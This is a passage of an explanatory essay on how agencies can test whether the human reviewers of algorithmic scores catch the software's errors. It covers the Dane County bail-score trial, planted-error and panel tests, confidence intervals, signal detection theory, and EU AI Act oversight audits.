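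The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model. It too recommended more unnecessary bail than the commissioners imposed. But Llama 3 is far weaker than newer models and did not have the rest of the file, so the test provides little evidence of what a current model could do with the same information as a commissioner.

These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial. Commissioners responded to the score. Among people rated five out of six for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But across all cases, 28% of people committed a new offence when the score was available and 27% when it was not, a difference small enough to be due to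 chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a perfect reviewer using a perfect score could have prevented little crime.

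### Cheaper tests

A trial like this takes years. An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate and wrongful override rate faster with smaller tests.

| Test | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cases with known answers | Share of planted wrong scores that the reviewer corrects | Share of planted correct scores that she changes | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
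| Have a panel decide the same cases without the score | Share of cases she overrides among those where the panel disagrees with the score | Share she overrides among those where the panel agrees with it | The panel may be wrong |
| Record her judgment before and after she sees the score | Share of wrong scores she still decides correctly after seeing them | Share of correct scores she decides wrongly after seeing them | Deciding first may make her more careful than usual |

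A benefits agency could plant errors by changing some of the scores in settled cases with solid evidence and slipping the files into caseworkers' queues. It would have to intercept the results so that no real claimant lost money. Caseworkers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are included. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands was a planted-error test, and a software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created another.

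Planted errors should resemble those the software makes. Reviewers can easily notice a score attached to the wrong person's file, but they might need an hour with the payslips to find that a score rests on a wrongly averaged income. If the agency plants only errors that are easy to notice, it will overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

A panel that judges cases without seeing the score is useful when nobody has a settled answer. The panel needs the same evidence as the reviewer, and its members should decide separately before they compare views. The results measure how far the reviewer agrees with careful colleagues, who may themselves be wrong. If the whole panel believes that an unexplained bank deposit is probably undeclared income, it will mark a caseworker wrong for accepting an honest explanation.

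Recording a reviewer's judgment before and after she sees the score separates her own mistakes from those the score causes. Suppose the score is wrong in 40 cases with known answers, and she decides 28 of them correctly before she sees it but only 20 afterwards. Her catch rate is 50%, and the score caused at least eight of her 20 final mistakes.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong scores and 200 correct ones. Caseworkers fix 15 of the wrong scores and change 10 of the correct ones, so the catch rate is 30% and the wrongful override rate is 5%. Both rates are imprecise because the samples are small. A 95% confidence interval is a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. Here it runs from about 19% to 44% for the catch rate and from about 3% to 9% for the wrongful override rate.

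If the software is wrong in 10% of real cases, the best estimate is that review adds a net 15 errors per 1,000 cases, but the 95% interval runs from about 15 fewer errors to about 45 more. So although the agency has learned that its caseworkers miss more than half of the software's errors, it still doesn't know whether review prevents more errors than it adds.

Planting four times as many cases would halve the uncertainty, leaving an interval from roughly no change to 30 more errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wrongful override rate, because it applies to the 900 cases in which the software is right. An agency that planted only cases the software got wrong could not measure that rate. The figures hold only if the planted cases are independent. If three caseworkers handled all 250, the results might reflect their habits, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

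Real audits can be much smaller than this. An audit in San Francisco checked about 22 of the 8,134 pretrial risk assessments that a local organisation completed in 2025. The Superior Court of California (2026) objected that this sample left a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points. The audit examined the accuracy of the assessments, not how judges used them, but a sample that small would also make a test of reviewers imprecise.

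### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can raise her catch rate just by objecting to more results. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this readiness to object from sensitivity, her ability to tell wrong results from right ones. It uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1:

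- sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate);
- reluctance to object = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful override rate)].

Take again the caseworker who becomes more suspicious after a warning about automation bias:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 50% |
| Wrongful override rate | 2% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| Reluctance to object | 1.29 | 0.78 |

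The reviewer's catch rate has risen by 20 points, which the agency might report as a success. But her sensitivity, meaning her ability to recognise errors, has barely changed. She just objects more often, which is why the warning raised the total error rate. Another warning is unlikely to help her, but access to the claimant's payslips might.

The theory assumes that a reviewer's level of suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong results, so the figures are approximations. It also treats all errors as equally hard to detect. An agency should calculate sensitivity separately for different sources of error, such as data mistakes and unusual family circumstances, because a caseworker may be much better at spotting one than the other.

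### Checklists and the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors could check compliance. They could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Or they could run an empirical test, watching overseers work for a set time and measuring whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

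Checklists are cheap and can expose an agency that has done nothing, but an agency could tick every box while its caseworkers caught only 5% of errors. Empirical tests would reveal that, but they need specialists in psychology or human–computer interaction, and a result from hiring may not apply to credit scoring. Langer and colleagues suggest an empirical test when a checklist result is unclear. This would miss an agency with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers, so regulators would also need to test some organisations at random.

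Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Definitions of fairness conflict, so auditors may not agree on which outputs an overseer should have caught. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the organisation explains its choices only afterwards. Small businesses would also struggle to know whether they were obeying the law.

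European and international standards bodies were still drafting oversight standards when the paper appeared. By December 2026, no standards body or government appears to have required the three-way comparison. Even the testing duty in the US government's memorandum M-25-21 does not require agencies to compare staff with and without the system.

### Proving automation bias in court

A test done in advance would also help in legal disputes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, considers how someone could prove that a company failed to make its overseers aware of automation bias, which can lead to a substantial fine. Awareness is a state of mind, so the best evidence of failure may be that the bias occurred. But establishing a bias takes many decisions, and a lawsuit usually concerns only one or a few. A single bad decision could just as well come from tiredness, ignorance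 or an honest difference of opinion.

A court could order an experiment that recreates the working conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would usually cost too much and take too long. They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who would study the instructions given to overseers and the records of their work. Time stamps might show that a caseworker approved 60 files in 20 minutes, which would be good evidence that she could not have read them. It wouldn't prove that the decision in dispute was wrong.

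Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with it. They would accept a checklist of causes and remedies if experts in psychology had verified it. Their proposal is more realistic than universal testing, but a company could follow the research faithfully and still not know how its own staff perform.

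### Disputed outcomes and artificial conditions

The validity of these tests depends on how they define an error. Rearrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so a defendant from a heavily policed neighbourhood may look riskier than he is. The Dane County analysis also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If only 5% of people respond to bail, most of the bail decisions counted as correct made someone pay or stay in jail without preventing an offence.

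Some decisions have no independent right answer to test reviewers against. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can check whether a court's judgment is right. A test of reviewers in sentencing could measure consistency or the accuracy of predictions, but not whether a sentence was just. Some mandates are also meant to ensure that a reviewer listens to the claimant or gives her an honest explanation, and an error rate doesn't measure either.

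Reviewers can perform better in tests than at work. People who know they are being watched may read more carefully, and a queue full of planted errors keeps them more alert than one in which 99 files in 100 are correct. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that people judge their own accuracy and the AI's better if they learn the right answer after each case. Caseworkers seldom learn it, so an experiment that provides this feedback may overstate how well they would perform at work. Experiments may also understate performance, because participants whose decisions affect no real claimant may not bother to check.

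Reviewers' performance can also change after the test. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old bail practices over several years. An agency that tests reviewers in their first week will probably measure them at their most attentive. It could instead plant a few cases every month, combine the results, and run a larger test whenever the software, the workload or much of the staff changes.

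### Who pays and who publishes

The agency that expects to save money from an algorithm should normally pay for the test. In the example above, reviewing 250 planted files at half an hour each would take 125 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the time to prepare them. Vendors should pay to test whether their screens and explanations help people find errors, but they can't test caseloads, which each customer sets for itself. Small agencies that use the same software could share the cost of a larger trial if they check whether their staff work under similar conditions.

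An outside body should design the test and hold the data, because the agency and the vendor both benefit from a good result. It should announce the outcome measure and the number of cases beforehand, so that nobody can later switch to a measure that makes the results look better. It should then publish both error rates with their uncertainty, overall and for groups the algorithm might treat differently. The planted files would have to stay secret until the agency stopped using them.

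Dane County volunteered for its trial, which few governments do, but it expanded use of the score before the results were known. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Danser and colleagues reported in January 2024 that the score had made no measurable difference. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the researchers had to follow people for two years, but the county could have withheld the score during that time or made its wider use conditional on the results.
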